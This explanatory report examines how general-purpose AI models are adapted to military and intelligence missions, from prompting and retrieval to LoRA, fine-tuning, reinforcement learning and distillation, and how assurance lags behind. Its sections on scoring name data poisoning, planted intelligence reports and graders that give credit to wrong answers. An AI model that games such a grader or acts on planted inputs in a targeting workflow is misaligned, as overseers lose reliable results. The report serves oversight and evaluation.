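# Adapting general-purpose AI models to new military and intelligence missions: speed, checking and control

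## What does it mean to give an AI model a new mission?

A general-purpose AI model is trained on broad data and can do many different tasks. The best-known examples are the large language models behind ChatGPT (OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic), Gemini (Google) and Grok (xAI), which take written requests and produce text, computer code or analysis. Armed forces and intelligence agencies now use such models. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) introduced a hub for them, GenAI.mil, in December 2025, according to ExecutiveGov's trade-press article *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

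General-purpose models are attractive partly because one model can take on a new job without anyone building a new system. The change takes minutes if new written instructions are enough, and hours to weeks if the model needs further training. Checking that the model does the new job safely and reliably usually takes longer, and in military work people may act on its output before the checks are done.

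### General-purpose and purpose-built models

Both sorts of model are built with machine learning. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the procedure. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains that in machine learning, developers let the model learn a procedure from many examples, with corrective feedback for wrong outputs. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A large language model may have billions of weights, and in general nobody can look at one and say what it stands for.

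A purpose-built model learns one job. Suppose a developer wants a model to find a certain missile launcher in aerial photographs. People label thousands of pictures as showing the launcher or not, and training adjusts the model's weights until its answers match the labels. The result is an image classifier. Testers can score it with two fractions whose meaning is clear, though commanders may disagree about how high the scores need to be. Precision is the share of the classifier's alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of real launchers that it finds. If 100 pictures in a test set show a launcher, and 90 of the classifier's 110 alarms are correct, its precision is 90/110, or about 82%, and its recall is 90/100, or 90%.

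Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to apply computer vision to drone video, shows the same approach in practice. The National Academies' *Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems* (2023), a chapter of a study for the Department of the Air Force (DAF), recounts how the Maven team searched the military's databases for existing formal requirements for help with such video. Once the team could tie a commercial algorithm to one of those requirements, its testers used the requirement to set verifiable performance measures. Each model then went through data checks, standalone tests, laboratory integration tests and live flights. Users accepted it after comparing it with their results without AI.

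A large language model has no single job of this kind. Its developer first trains it on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, and then usually trains it further to follow instructions. Because the text includes manuals, legal arguments, translations, news reports and computer programs, a model that predicts it well picks up patterns useful for all of them. A user's instruction then determines which of those patterns the model uses. Developers do not always know in advance what will work. The Department of Defense guidebook mentions that ChatGPT's ability to write programs from a general description somewhat surprised its developers.

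Testers may therefore have to establish not only how well a model does a specified task but also which other tasks it is reliable for, and the list of other tasks has no obvious end. In February 2025 the guidebook described the testing of generative AI as a discipline still in its infancy and left a fuller treatment to a later edition.

### Mission, retasking, adaptation, assurance

In this report, a mission is a defined job in a defined setting, with its own users, data and consequences of error. For example, the general task of summarising documents becomes a mission when the job is to summarise mechanics' reports for the supervisors of an aircraft depot, because that determines who reads the summary, what goes into it and what happens when it is wrong.

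Retasking means using a model already in service for a mission that nobody chose or tested it for. Adaptation is any technical step that fits a model to a task, such as new instructions, added documents, connections to other software or further training. Retasking may involve no adaptation beyond a user typing a different question, and engineers may adapt a model extensively for the mission it already has.

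Assurance is all the evidence and review that justifies relying on a system for a given mission. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI require a system to have "explicit, well-defined uses", and testing and assurance apply within those uses. The guidebook similarly defines accreditation as an official certification that a model is acceptable for a specific purpose. Under that definition, nobody can accredit a model for general use, although general use is, in a sense, what buyers of general-purpose models are paying for.

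### A new task, a new version or a new setting

People often speak of "updating" or "redeploying" a model without saying which of several things has changed. It helps to keep three apart.

A new task for the same model leaves the weights as they were. Yesterday the model summarised reports and today it ranks them.

When a supplier updates a model for the same task, by contrast, the weights change while the job, users and instructions stay the same. Speakers told the National Academies committee that performance could change significantly with every update to a fielded model. The Pentagon's 30-day rule for new models concerns this kind of change.

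A new setting can mean different users, data, tools or classification levels. A model that drafts orders for spare parts is in a new setting once somebody connects it to the ordering system and lets it place the orders itself. The model and task may look the same, but a mistake that would previously have stayed in a draft can now send a part to the wrong base.

The distinction matters because the kind of change affects how much earlier test evidence still applies. Regression testing is a standard way to test changes. The Department of Defense guidebook defines it as retesting after a change in design or mission environment with inputs whose earlier results are known. This works well for a new version because the old test questions are still the right ones. In a new setting, the old questions remain relevant but may no longer resemble what the model will encounter. A new task may have no earlier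 results to compare with, so someone has to work out what a good answer looks like before testing can start. Real cases often combine the three kinds of change.

### From maintenance reports to targets

A hypothetical air force depot uses a large language model to summarise maintenance reports. Mechanics write up what they found on each aircraft, the model condenses each report to a few lines, and a supervisor reads those lines and decides what to do next. The depot's staff have tested the tool on several hundred old reports and are happy with it.

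A strike cell, the staff who prepare attacks, hears about the tool. Its officers also have too much to read. Without changing the model's weights, they replace its instructions with a page of their own, connect it to a store of intelligence reports and ask it to rank possible targets by importance.

| | Summarising maintenance reports | Ranking possible targets |
|---|---|---|
| Model and weights | The same | The same |
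| Data | Mechanics' reports in a familiar format | Intelligence reports of mixed quality, some of which an enemy may have planted |
| User | Depot supervisor | Strike cell |
| Output | A summary of one report | An ordered list that draws on many reports |
| Serious error | A missed fault and an unsafe aircraft | An attack on the wrong people, or a missed threat |
| How an error comes to light | The supervisor opens the report or inspects the aircraft | Possibly after the strike, possibly never |
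| Main body of law | Safety and record-keeping rules | The law of armed conflict |

A missed crack in a wing can kill a crew, but the maintenance supervisor can check the model's work against the full report and the aircraft itself. The strike cell may have no independent way to check, and it used the model because it didn't have time to read everything.

The depot's test results do not help much either. Suppose the model left an important detail out of 2 summaries in every 100. That figure measures omissions from summaries of single documents. It does not give an error rate for a ranking, where the model has to weigh documents against each other and one misread report can push a school above an ammunition store. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), another chapter of the Air Force study, makes a related point about images. It states that fielded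 models will certainly meet conditions absent from their training data, and that a wrong label on an unfamiliar object sounds trivial until it informs a high-risk targeting decision.

The applicable law also changes. Under the law of armed conflict, attackers must distinguish military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and they must not attack when they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. These rules have no bearing on a summary of a hydraulic leak, but they apply directly to what the strike cell does with its list.

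### Security, performance and law

A military AI system may have to pass several checks, which outsiders and sometimes buyers easily confuse. The guidebook lists separate certifications for safety, cybersecurity, interoperability with other forces' systems, and particular platforms or missions. Three kinds of check matter most for a retasked language model.

An authority to operate is the formal US decision that a system is secure enough to run on a government network. It covers matters such as who can get into the system and where the data go. For AI systems, the Department of Defense guidebook adds data poisoning, in which someone deliberately corrupts the data used to build a model. An authority to operate does not show that the system does its task well. If the depot and the strike cell shared a network, the existing authority might remain valid after the retasking, but it would not show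 whether the ranking was any good.

A capability evaluation tests whether the system does the intended task, how often it fails and in what way. The National Academies chapter describes two traditional stages of testing. Developmental testing establishes whether a system meets its technical specifications, and operational testing establishes whether representative users can accomplish a mission with it under realistic conditions. A model could rank a tidy set of practice targets correctly and still fail operationally because tired officers stop questioning its first suggestion.

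Published test scores for commercial models rarely show how well a model will perform on a new mission. *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation*, by two researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that targeting, logistics, cyber defence and intelligence work need different measures of success. The researchers also searched a large archive of research papers for studies that benchmark language models, and found that only about 2% concerned defence, most of them on cyberattacks and biosecurity. The exact share deserves some caution, because it comes from what they call a simple search and they were proposing a benchmarking project of their own. It also leaves out classified testing.

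In a legal review, lawyers may examine whether a weapon is lawful at all or advise on whether a particular attack would be. The Pentagon has an additional approval process for autonomous weapons, meaning systems that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The strike cell's ranking tool does not fit that definition because people still choose the target and order the attack, but it could influence who is killed. A good security record would not settle whether any given strike is lawful.

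### The US bodies involved

Several US organisations share responsibility for this work. The one closest to general-purpose models is the office that leads the Pentagon's department-wide use of AI. The Pentagon renamed it from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), a repost of the official announcement. The change followed a presidential order for federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The new name does not mean that the office has acquired a new kind of technology, and existing AI regulations still apply.

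Cameron Stanley heads the office, whose chief has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering since August 2025. Its programmes include the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence and supports command decisions. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, an article for the trade site DefenseScoop, that the office's redesigned website named only Stanley and his principal deputy, and that Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who was running Maven. It matters who can approve or refuse a unit's request to use Maven for something new.

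The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is a Pentagon official who oversees operational testing, mainly of major programmes, and reports to the secretary of defense and to Congress. The armed services' own test agencies carry out most of the tests. Congress created the post so that the people who develop a weapon would not be the only judges of whether it works.

The intelligence agencies both supply and use the material that a targeting model would process. Some belong to the Pentagon, such as the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery, but the Central Intelligence Agency does not. The Director of National Intelligence coordinates the agencies and, according to ExecutiveGov, also leads the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that coordinates federal work on AI.

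### The speed gap

The speed gap is the difference between the time it takes to adapt a model to a mission and the time it takes to assure it for that mission. Suppose the strike cell sets up its ranking tool in one day. Testers then need 60 days to collect past cases, get targeting specialists to agree on the right rankings, run the model and take the results to the lawyers. The speed gap is 59 days. If the adaptation had required three weeks of further training, the gap would have been 39 days, even though testing took just as long. The gap can therefore widen just because adaptation gets easier.

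During those 59 days the strike cell has a tool that runs and appears to work. Its officers can wait, use it anyway, or use it for something less dangerous in the meantime. The case for flexibility is strong here, because needs in war change faster than procurement, and a unit that can adapt an existing model to a new problem in an afternoon may save lives.

The risk comes from the same property. The launcher classifier described earlier cannot rank targets, and anyone who tried to use it for that would see the failure at once. A language model will nearly always produce a fluent ranking, with reasons, whether or not the ranking is any good. Nothing in the output shows whether the model has been tested for that use. Giving a language model a new mission also involves fewer steps that make people stop and check. With Maven, matching an algorithm to a requirement and writing a request for proposals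 led the team to decide how it would test the result. The strike cell only changed a page of instructions, and nobody there has to decide how to test the result unless a rule or a superior requires it.

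## How is a model adapted, and how long does it take?

The strike cell adapted its model in a day, with a page of instructions and a connection to a store of intelligence reports. Those are two of the least demanding methods. More demanding methods change the model's weights and require training examples, people who can run a training job, and graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. Engineers measure large jobs in GPU hours, the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours they run.

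The light methods are also the easiest to reverse, so developers usually try them first. Many working systems combine several.

### Instructions and examples in the prompt

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts which tokens should come next. All of the input affects the prediction, so a user can change what the model does by changing the text that precedes a request. The strike cell's prompt might describe the job, define "importance", set the format of the list and tell the model to mark doubtful reports. The officers might add three old cases with an experienced targeting specialist's rankings. They then try the prompt on a few more cases and reword it to correct errors in the output.

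Adapting a model by putting a few examples in its prompt takes minutes to hours and needs no other training data. It uses no computing power beyond what running the model normally requires, and anyone who can use the model can do it. The model's weights don't change, and deleting the added text undoes the adaptation.

The wording of a prompt can have a large and sometimes unpredictable effect on results. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which changing only the prompt's formatting moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. That was an extreme result from 2024, and current models may well be less sensitive to formatting, but it is a reason to retest a working prompt after even a small edit. A model can also take in only a limited number of tokens at once, so longer instructions and examples leave less room for the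 reports themselves.

### Documents and tools

Retrieval gives a model facts that its instructions don't contain. Engineers first split documents into short passages and build a searchable index. When a user asks a question, software finds the passages that best match it and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) describe a retrieval system that their company, EdgeRunner AI, built to run on military users' own devices. The user selects a document and asks a question, and the system answers with links to the passages it used.

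Indexing a small collection may take a few hours, but a large one with mixed formats and access restrictions can take much longer. Indexing does not change the model's weights, and removing a document from the index removes it from future answers. The weak point is the search, because if it misses the one report that matters, the model may still answer fluently from the other passages or from its general training.

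A developer can adapt a model by giving it tools, such as a database query or a mapping program, and describing each one in the prompt. When the model produces a request in the right format, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result as new input. An agent is a model that runs in this loop, taking a series of actions towards a goal.

Each action an agent takes requires another call to the model, so agents cost more to run than simple question-answering. FitzGerald and colleagues estimated that an agent's research task would take an average of 15 calls and use about 628,000 input tokens and 22,000 output tokens. At the GPT-5 prices they used, each task would cost about $1, compared with about 4 cents for an ordinary question.

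Connecting an existing tool may take an afternoon and, again, does not change the model's weights. Disconnecting the tool stops further actions but does not reverse earlier ones. If the agent has already ordered the wrong part or sent a message, someone has to deal with the consequences.

### Adapters and low-rank adaptation

When prompts and documents are not enough, a developer can train the model further. In supervised fine-tuning, people or other models prepare pairs of inputs and good answers. The training program feeds in each input, compares the model's predictions with the answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the answer more likely. It goes through the whole set, often several times.

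Training every weight in a large model takes a lot of memory, because the program must hold several extra numbers for each weight. It also produces another complete model for each task. In *LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation, Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft (2021) proposed a less demanding method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them.

A language model keeps most of its weights in large grids of numbers, called matrices. Suppose that one of these matrices, W, has d rows and k columns. Full fine-tuning can change all dk numbers in it. Low-rank adaptation replaces W with

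W′ = W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The product BA is the same size as W, so the two add up number by number. The developer chooses r, the rank, to be much smaller than d or k. Training adjusts only A and B, which together contain r(d + k) numbers.

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning trains 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers. Low-rank adaptation with a rank of 8 trains 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or about 0.4% as many.

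However, BA can change the matrix's output in at most r independent directions, here 8 instead of 4,096. Hu and colleagues hypothesised that this limit would rarely matter, because the change a new task requires is simple compared with everything the model learned in its original training. B starts as all zeros, so BA is zero and the model behaves exactly as before until training begins.

The paper's largest test used GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. Training memory fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and training ran about 25% faster. The saved adapter took up 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for a full copy of the model.

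The adaptation is added to the model's weights, so it is easy to swap. To switch from the maintenance mission to the ranking mission, software subtracts BA from the weights and adds B′A′, the product of the two matrices trained for the new mission. It can also leave W unchanged and add the adapter's contribution while processing each request. A single server can then hold many adapters in memory and apply a different one to each request, so the depot and the strike cell could share a base model. Hu and colleagues calculated that 100 adapted versions of GPT-3 would take up about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for 100 full copies.

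Low-rank adaptation can also be used outside language models. *Memory-Efficient Policy Libraries with Low-Rank Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to robot control, with one base controller and separate adapters for different tasks.

Removing an adapter restores the base model exactly. An adapter is trained to fit one particular set of base model weights, so if the supplier replaces the base model, the developer will probably have to retrain the adapter and will certainly have to retest it.

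A small file can change a model's behaviour a great deal, so testers cannot judge the importance of an adaptation by its size. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to adjust 13 numbers, totalling 26 bytes, in a model with about 8 billion weights. The adapted model scored 91% on a set of school mathematics problems.

### When adapters match full fine-tuning

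Researchers have disagreed about how much quality a developer gives up by using an adapter. The most systematic comparison is *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) by Thinking Machines Lab, a US company that sells a fine-tuning service. The company trained models from two open-weight families, Llama and Qwen, with adapters of rank 1 to 512 and compared the results with full fine-tuning. It searched for the best learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) in every condition, because a poor choice can make either method look worse than it is.

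Adapters performed as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized sets of instructions and reasoning examples, provided that they covered all the model's layers and the training set fit within their capacity. Hu and colleagues had adapted only some of the matrices. When the training set exceeded an adapter's capacity, the adapter kept learning but fell behind full fine-tuning. Adapters also needed a learning rate about ten times higher, and in some settings their performance suffered more when the program processed many examples at once.

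The lab's figures allow a rough estimate of an adapter's capacity limit. A rank-1 adapter on the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 has about 3 million weights, so a rank-8 adapter has about 24 million. Earlier research suggests that a network can store about 2 bits per weight, and memorising typical training text takes about 1 bit per token. At those rates, the rank-8 adapter could hold around 48 million tokens, or a few hundred books. The estimate is crude because the aim of training is not to memorise, and the lab calls the measurement of capacity an open question.

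Adapters also reduce the computation needed for training. For a square matrix with N rows, one pass of full fine-tuning takes 3N² multiplications: N² to produce the output, N² to pass the error signal back and N² to work out how each weight should change. Low-rank adaptation replaces the last N² with a much smaller amount and needs 2N² + 6Nr in total, where r is the adapter's rank. With N = 4,096 and r = 8, this is about 67% of the multiplications needed for full fine-tuning.

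Other results mostly agree. Alderete and colleagues, most of them at Fiddler AI, trained small models to sort prompts into safe and unsafe. At conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning was 2 to 3 percentage points more accurate than training adapters. For one of their two model designs, they chose both learning rates by the same search, and the gap closed. Training the models with adapters to give a one-sentence reason after the verdict added 4 points, more than the original gap. *SRPO* (2026), which covers training models for long reasoning tasks, reports that rank-128 adapters reached 97.8% of full fine-tuning's accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, with about a third of the GPU memory.

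More teams can train an adapter than can fully fine-tune a model, because an adapter needs less hardware. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts full fine-tuning of a 70-billion-weight model at a minimum of 560 gigabytes of memory and eight A100s, a type of data-centre GPU, and training a rank-16 adapter at 145 gigabytes and two A100s. Free software and written instructions are also available. *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, explains how to reproduce the Thinking Machines results. A small team with an open-weight model and one server can therefore train an adapter. For a closed model such as Claude or GPT, the team needs the supplier's cooperation.

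### Full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning uses the same kinds of examples but updates all the model's weights. It makes most sense when the developer has a great deal of new material. For example, FitzGerald and colleagues built EdgeRunner 20B, a military model, by training gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on 1.6 million question-and-answer records drawn from military documents and websites.

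People could not have written that many records, so language models did most of the work. One model summarised each document. A second wrote questions and answers about each section, using the summary as background. A third graded every pair, passed the good ones, rewrote those with small faults and discarded the rest.

The team made more than 40 full training runs, partly because results depended heavily on settings. In three trial runs that differed only in learning rate, a tenfold increase raised the error on infantry questions from 35% to 515% above the final model's. The length of a single run can therefore be a poor guide to how long a fine-tuning project takes.

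EdgeRunner reports that its model matched or beat GPT-5 on most of its military tests. In 12 comparisons, covering four tests at three levels of reasoning effort, its model won three, lost two and tied seven. In one of the ties, on the cyber operations test at medium effort, its error rate was 39% higher than GPT-5's, but with only 142 questions the difference could easily have been chance. Alderete and colleagues point out in their own study that failing to find a significant difference does not show that two systems are equal. EdgeRunner also wrote the tests and used another language model to grade the answers. It keeps the tests hidden for security reasons, although it invites US military staff and civil servants to audit them. GPT-5 is also ageing, and OpenAI plans to shut it down on 11 December 2026.

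Still, the project shows that a company can turn a freely available model into a military one that works without a network connection. The developer can easily go back to the original model if it keeps the original weights. Removing one part of what the new model learned is much harder, because the training has spread it across billions of weights. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found in its experiments that full fine-tuning moved the weights about seven times as far as an adapter did. Full fine-tuning also changed the layers that convert text to numbers and back, while the adapter left them unchanged. Training can damage abilities the model already had, so testers need results on old tasks as well as new ones.

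### Reinforcement learning on a task with a score

Supervised fine-tuning requires good answers for the model to copy, whereas reinforcement learning requires only a way to score the model's answers. Reinforcement learning is therefore useful when a good answer is easier to recognise than to write. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* gives code as an example, because software can check automatically whether a program compiles and passes its tests.

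*Reinforcement fine-tuning*, OpenAI's guide to its commercial service, lists five steps for the customer. The customer writes a grader that gives each response a numerical score, uploads a set of tasks with some held back for checking, starts the job, monitors the scores of versions saved during training, and deploys one. During training, the system produces several answers to each task, grades them, and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

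In a common version of the method, the model answers each problem several times, and the training signal for each answer is its score minus the group's average. Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25, so each right answer gets a signal of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, and each wrong one gets −0.25. If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every signal is 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem. This is why OpenAI warns that the method cannot help a model with a 0% success rate.

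The method can work with very few examples. OpenAI suggests starting with several dozen to a few hundred. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small mathematics model on a single problem. Its score on 500 test problems rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as when it was trained on about 1,200 examples. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology.

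Training seems mainly to have drawn out abilities that the model already had, so these results do not mean that a model can learn a new field from one example. The base model could often solve Wang and colleagues' best training problems before any training. With some examples, part of the gain came from the model learning to present its answers in the expected format. The team even got an improvement of about 27 points by rewarding only more varied output, with no score for correctness. Training on one example still took a lot of computing, because the program generated 1,024 answers to the same problem at every step, or about 1.4 million over 1,400 steps.

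Adapters also work well for reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab found that even rank-1 adapters, the smallest kind, matched full fine-tuning in its mathematics experiments. The lab attributes this to the small amount of information in a right-or-wrong score, about one bit per attempt. Ten thousand problems with 32 attempts each provide at most 320,000 bits, which a rank-1 adapter can store. The review *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites separate work in which adapters matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning when the score came from human preferences.

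Commercial prices give some idea of what reinforcement fine-tuning costs. OpenAI's *How billing works for the RFT API* lists $100 per hour of training on o4-mini, the only model its service supports, plus the cost of any model used for grading. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a similar service that automatically pauses a job when its cost reaches $5,000. At OpenAI's hourly rate, $5,000 would buy 50 hours of training, excluding grading costs.

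Whether reinforcement fine-tuning is worth the money depends on the task. Jesson's *Is OpenAI's Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (RFT) Worth It?*, written for the software company TensorZero, compared it with supervised fine-tuning on three tasks. It helped with coding by an agent, where supervised fine-tuning had failed, and with data extraction when there were few examples, but it made customer service worse. It cost 100 to 700 times as much as supervised fine-tuning on the same data.

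A provider can also withdraw access to fine-tuning. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Models they have already fine-tuned will run only until OpenAI retires the base model, which for GPT-4.1 will happen on 14 January 2027. A military user that runs an open-weight model on its own servers avoids this problem but has to do the training itself.

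### Training a smaller model on a larger one

A large model may be too slow or expensive for a mission, or too big to run on a laptop in the field. Distillation trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". In the simplest form, the teacher generates answers to many questions, and developers use supervised fine-tuning to train the student on those answers.

In a newer form, on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the training program compares the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to each token in it. Where the teacher's probability is much lower, training lowers the student's. The student gets feedback on its own mistakes, which may never occur in answers written by the teacher. The method usually requires full access to the teacher's probabilities, so it is easiest for organisations that own or can run both models.

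Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) explains that distillation is faster than reinforcement learning because it gives feedback on every token rather than one score for a whole attempt. It cites a report by Qwen3's developers that distillation took about a tenth of the GPU hours. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes reproducing the Qwen3 result. Maginative's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models*, a trade-press article, reports that reaching about 70% on AIME 2024 took 1,800 GPU hours with distillation and 17,920 with reinforcement learning. On a server with eight GPUs running constantly, that is about 9 days instead of 93. These sources draw on one another, so they are not three independent measurements.

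Later work has cut the time further. In *Lightning OPD*, Wu, Han and Cai calculated the teacher's probabilities in advance and trained an 8-billion-weight model to score 69.9% on the same competition in 30 GPU hours, or under four hours on eight GPUs. In LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026), a distillation experiment with a 35-billion-weight model on a single eight-GPU server transferred a habit of shorter reasoning without a loss in performance.

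Most of these figures come from mathematics problems with known answers. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a researcher's note on a paper about the method's failures, describes the method as brittle on long tasks, the kind agents perform. A student model may also learn its teacher's errors. If the training goes wrong, the developer can restore the student's earlier weights.

### Where adaptation fails

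Some missions remain out of reach however quickly the training runs.

Missing knowledge is one obstacle. A prompt can make a model aware of a radar that an enemy installed last week only if somebody includes that fact. Retrieval helps if a report exists and the search finds it. Fine-tuning can add knowledge, but EdgeRunner needed 1.6 million records to cover broad military knowledge, and training can't include facts that emerge later. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends adapters for changes of style or format and full fine-tuning for deep changes in knowledge. That is a sensible starting point, though the Thinking Machines results suggest that the amount of material matters more than whether it teaches style or knowledge.

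Labelled data may be scarce, and the labels may be wrong. Only a handful of specialists may be able to say what the right ranking was for the strike cell, and they have other work. Alderete and colleagues audited an established public data set before using it and found that 219 of its 1,964 test items also appeared in the training data, 34 of them with a different label. After training on about 29,000 cleaned examples, their small models beat a larger model given only instructions, on tests that resembled the training data. But the trained models wrongly flagged 27% to 66% of unfamiliar, harmless prompts that looked harmful, compared with 2% to 3% for the larger model. A unit with few examples may do better with a good prompt than with training.

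General-purpose models can also be difficult to adapt to unusual sensors, because they learn mainly from text and ordinary images, which sonar recordings and raw radar returns don't resemble. Developers may have to convert the signal into a picture or a written description, which can lose important detail, or build and train a new input component. An adapter adjusts what the model has already learned, and the model may have learned little that applies to these signals. A purpose-built model, like the launcher classifier, may be a better choice.

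The hardest cases have no clear measure of success. OpenAI advises customers to check whether qualified experts, working independently with the same information, reach the same answer. If they don't, the task may be too ambiguous for reinforcement fine-tuning. Targeting officers could reasonably disagree about which of two bridges matters more, because the answer depends on the commander's plan. The strike cell could train its model to match past decisions, but the model would then be rewarded for agreeing with earlier officers even when they were wrong.

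Even a carefully designed grader can reward a wrong answer. In OpenAI's example, a model reads a company's security policy and answers questions about it. The grader gives half the marks for the verdict and half for the explanation, so a response with the wrong verdict can still earn up to half the marks. This partial credit may be harmless in a security questionnaire, but a strike cell using a model trained this way would need to know about it.

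The times in the table are rough estimates for a team that already has its data, software and hardware. Collecting and labelling examples can take longer than the training.

| Method | Typical time | What changes | What a tester would need to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and examples | Minutes to hours | The text that precedes each request | The exact prompt, and results on cases that its writers did not use |
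| Document retrieval | Hours to days | The passages the model receives | The document store, and how often the search misses or returns outdated or planted reports |
| Tools and agents | Hours to weeks | The actions that the model's output can trigger | Every tool and permission, and logs of complete runs, including failures |
| Adapter | Hours to days | A small set of added weights | The base model's version, the training examples, and results with and without the adapter |
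| Full fine-tuning | Days to weeks | Potentially every weight | The data and settings, the number of runs tried, and results on old and new tasks |
| Reinforcement learning | Hours to weeks | An adapter or the model's own weights | The grader, evidence that experts agree with it, and wrong answers that scored well |
| Distillation | Hours to weeks | The smaller model's weights | The teacher's identity and known errors, and the student's results on full-length mission tasks |

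## What have defence and intelligence bodies done with this flexibility?

The Pentagon's best-documented uses of general-purpose models rely on the quickest ways of adapting them. Staff type instructions into a commercial model, attach documents, or save a set of instructions as an agent that colleagues can reuse. There is much less public evidence of further training on military data. Most of the numbers come from Pentagon officials or from companies that sell to the department, and some conflict.

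### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's hub for commercial models, is open to service members, civilian staff and contractors. The War Department (2025) announced its launch on 9 December 2025 and named Google's Gemini for Government as the first model. The department certified the platform for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. It also claimed that document retrieval and Google Search make the answers reliable and greatly reduce the risk of invented ones, but it gave no error rates.

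In *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026), an essay for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Joshua Marcuse reports that the Pentagon took 54 days to get from the launch order to a working platform. By August 2026, he writes, the platform had 1.7 million active users, who had created 100,000 custom agents. Marcuse has an interest in the platform's success because he is director of defence strategy at Google Public Sector, which supplies it with Gemini. He also recommends that other agencies copy it.

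Officials give the same number of GenAI.mil users but don't always count the same thing. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, cited 1.7 million users at the end of June, according to the ExecutiveGov article *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026). In September, James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, told a conference that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel "have used" the platform, a total that would include inactive users who tried it only once. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026) also reports Mazol's estimate that about 500,000 of the 1.7 million use generative AI nearly every day.

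The percentages differ too. Marcuse puts 1.7 million at 42% of the defence population, which implies about 4 million people, while Mazol's figures work out at 57%. A day after Harper's article, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a higher official count. A platform's users in one week can't outnumber its total users to date, so Mazol may have been repeating the summer's figure.

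The counts of agents vary more. A Pentagon press release of 1 May, quoted in DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026), claimed that personnel had deployed "hundreds of thousands of agents" in five months. But in April a senior official had put the number at 100,000, and two months after the press release Stanley put it at just over 100,000. The lower figure looks more reliable. Neither figure shows how many agents people still use, or how many take actions of their own rather than storing a useful prompt.

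Marcuse's other milestone is the release of Gemini 3.5 Flash, which reached GenAI.mil and the public on the same day, 19 May 2026. This left Pentagon staff no time to test the public version before colleagues could start using it. Google may have given testers early access, but Marcuse doesn't mention any.

Adding a new supplier took much longer than updating an existing one. The Pentagon announced ChatGPT for GenAI.mil on 9 February (MeriTalk, *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*), but personnel could not use it until 31 August, 203 days later. Announcements are evidently a poor guide to what people can use. MeriTalk also described Grok as already the platform's second model in February, but *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) dates the arrival of both models to the end of August.

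Most of the work users describe is clerical. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* summarises early reviews in which users praised the platform for memos, slides and award nominations but doubted that it added much military strength. Even office work can have unexpected consequences. In *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, Hale (2026) describes staff using GenAI.mil for documents that legislators rely on to oversee the Pentagon.

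### Tools that units build for themselves

Some units have gone beyond office work. The GenAI.mil Task Force places technical experts in operational units to build tools with the people who will use them (Collins, 2026, *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation*). One of its leaders, Army Captain Ryan Hetrick, described some results at a conference on 6 November 2026.

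According to the trade site MeriTalk, Hetrick's team worked in a tent at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, with soldiers from the 101st Airborne Division. The agent they built cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. Another agent, built for the White House task force on the football World Cup, cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds.

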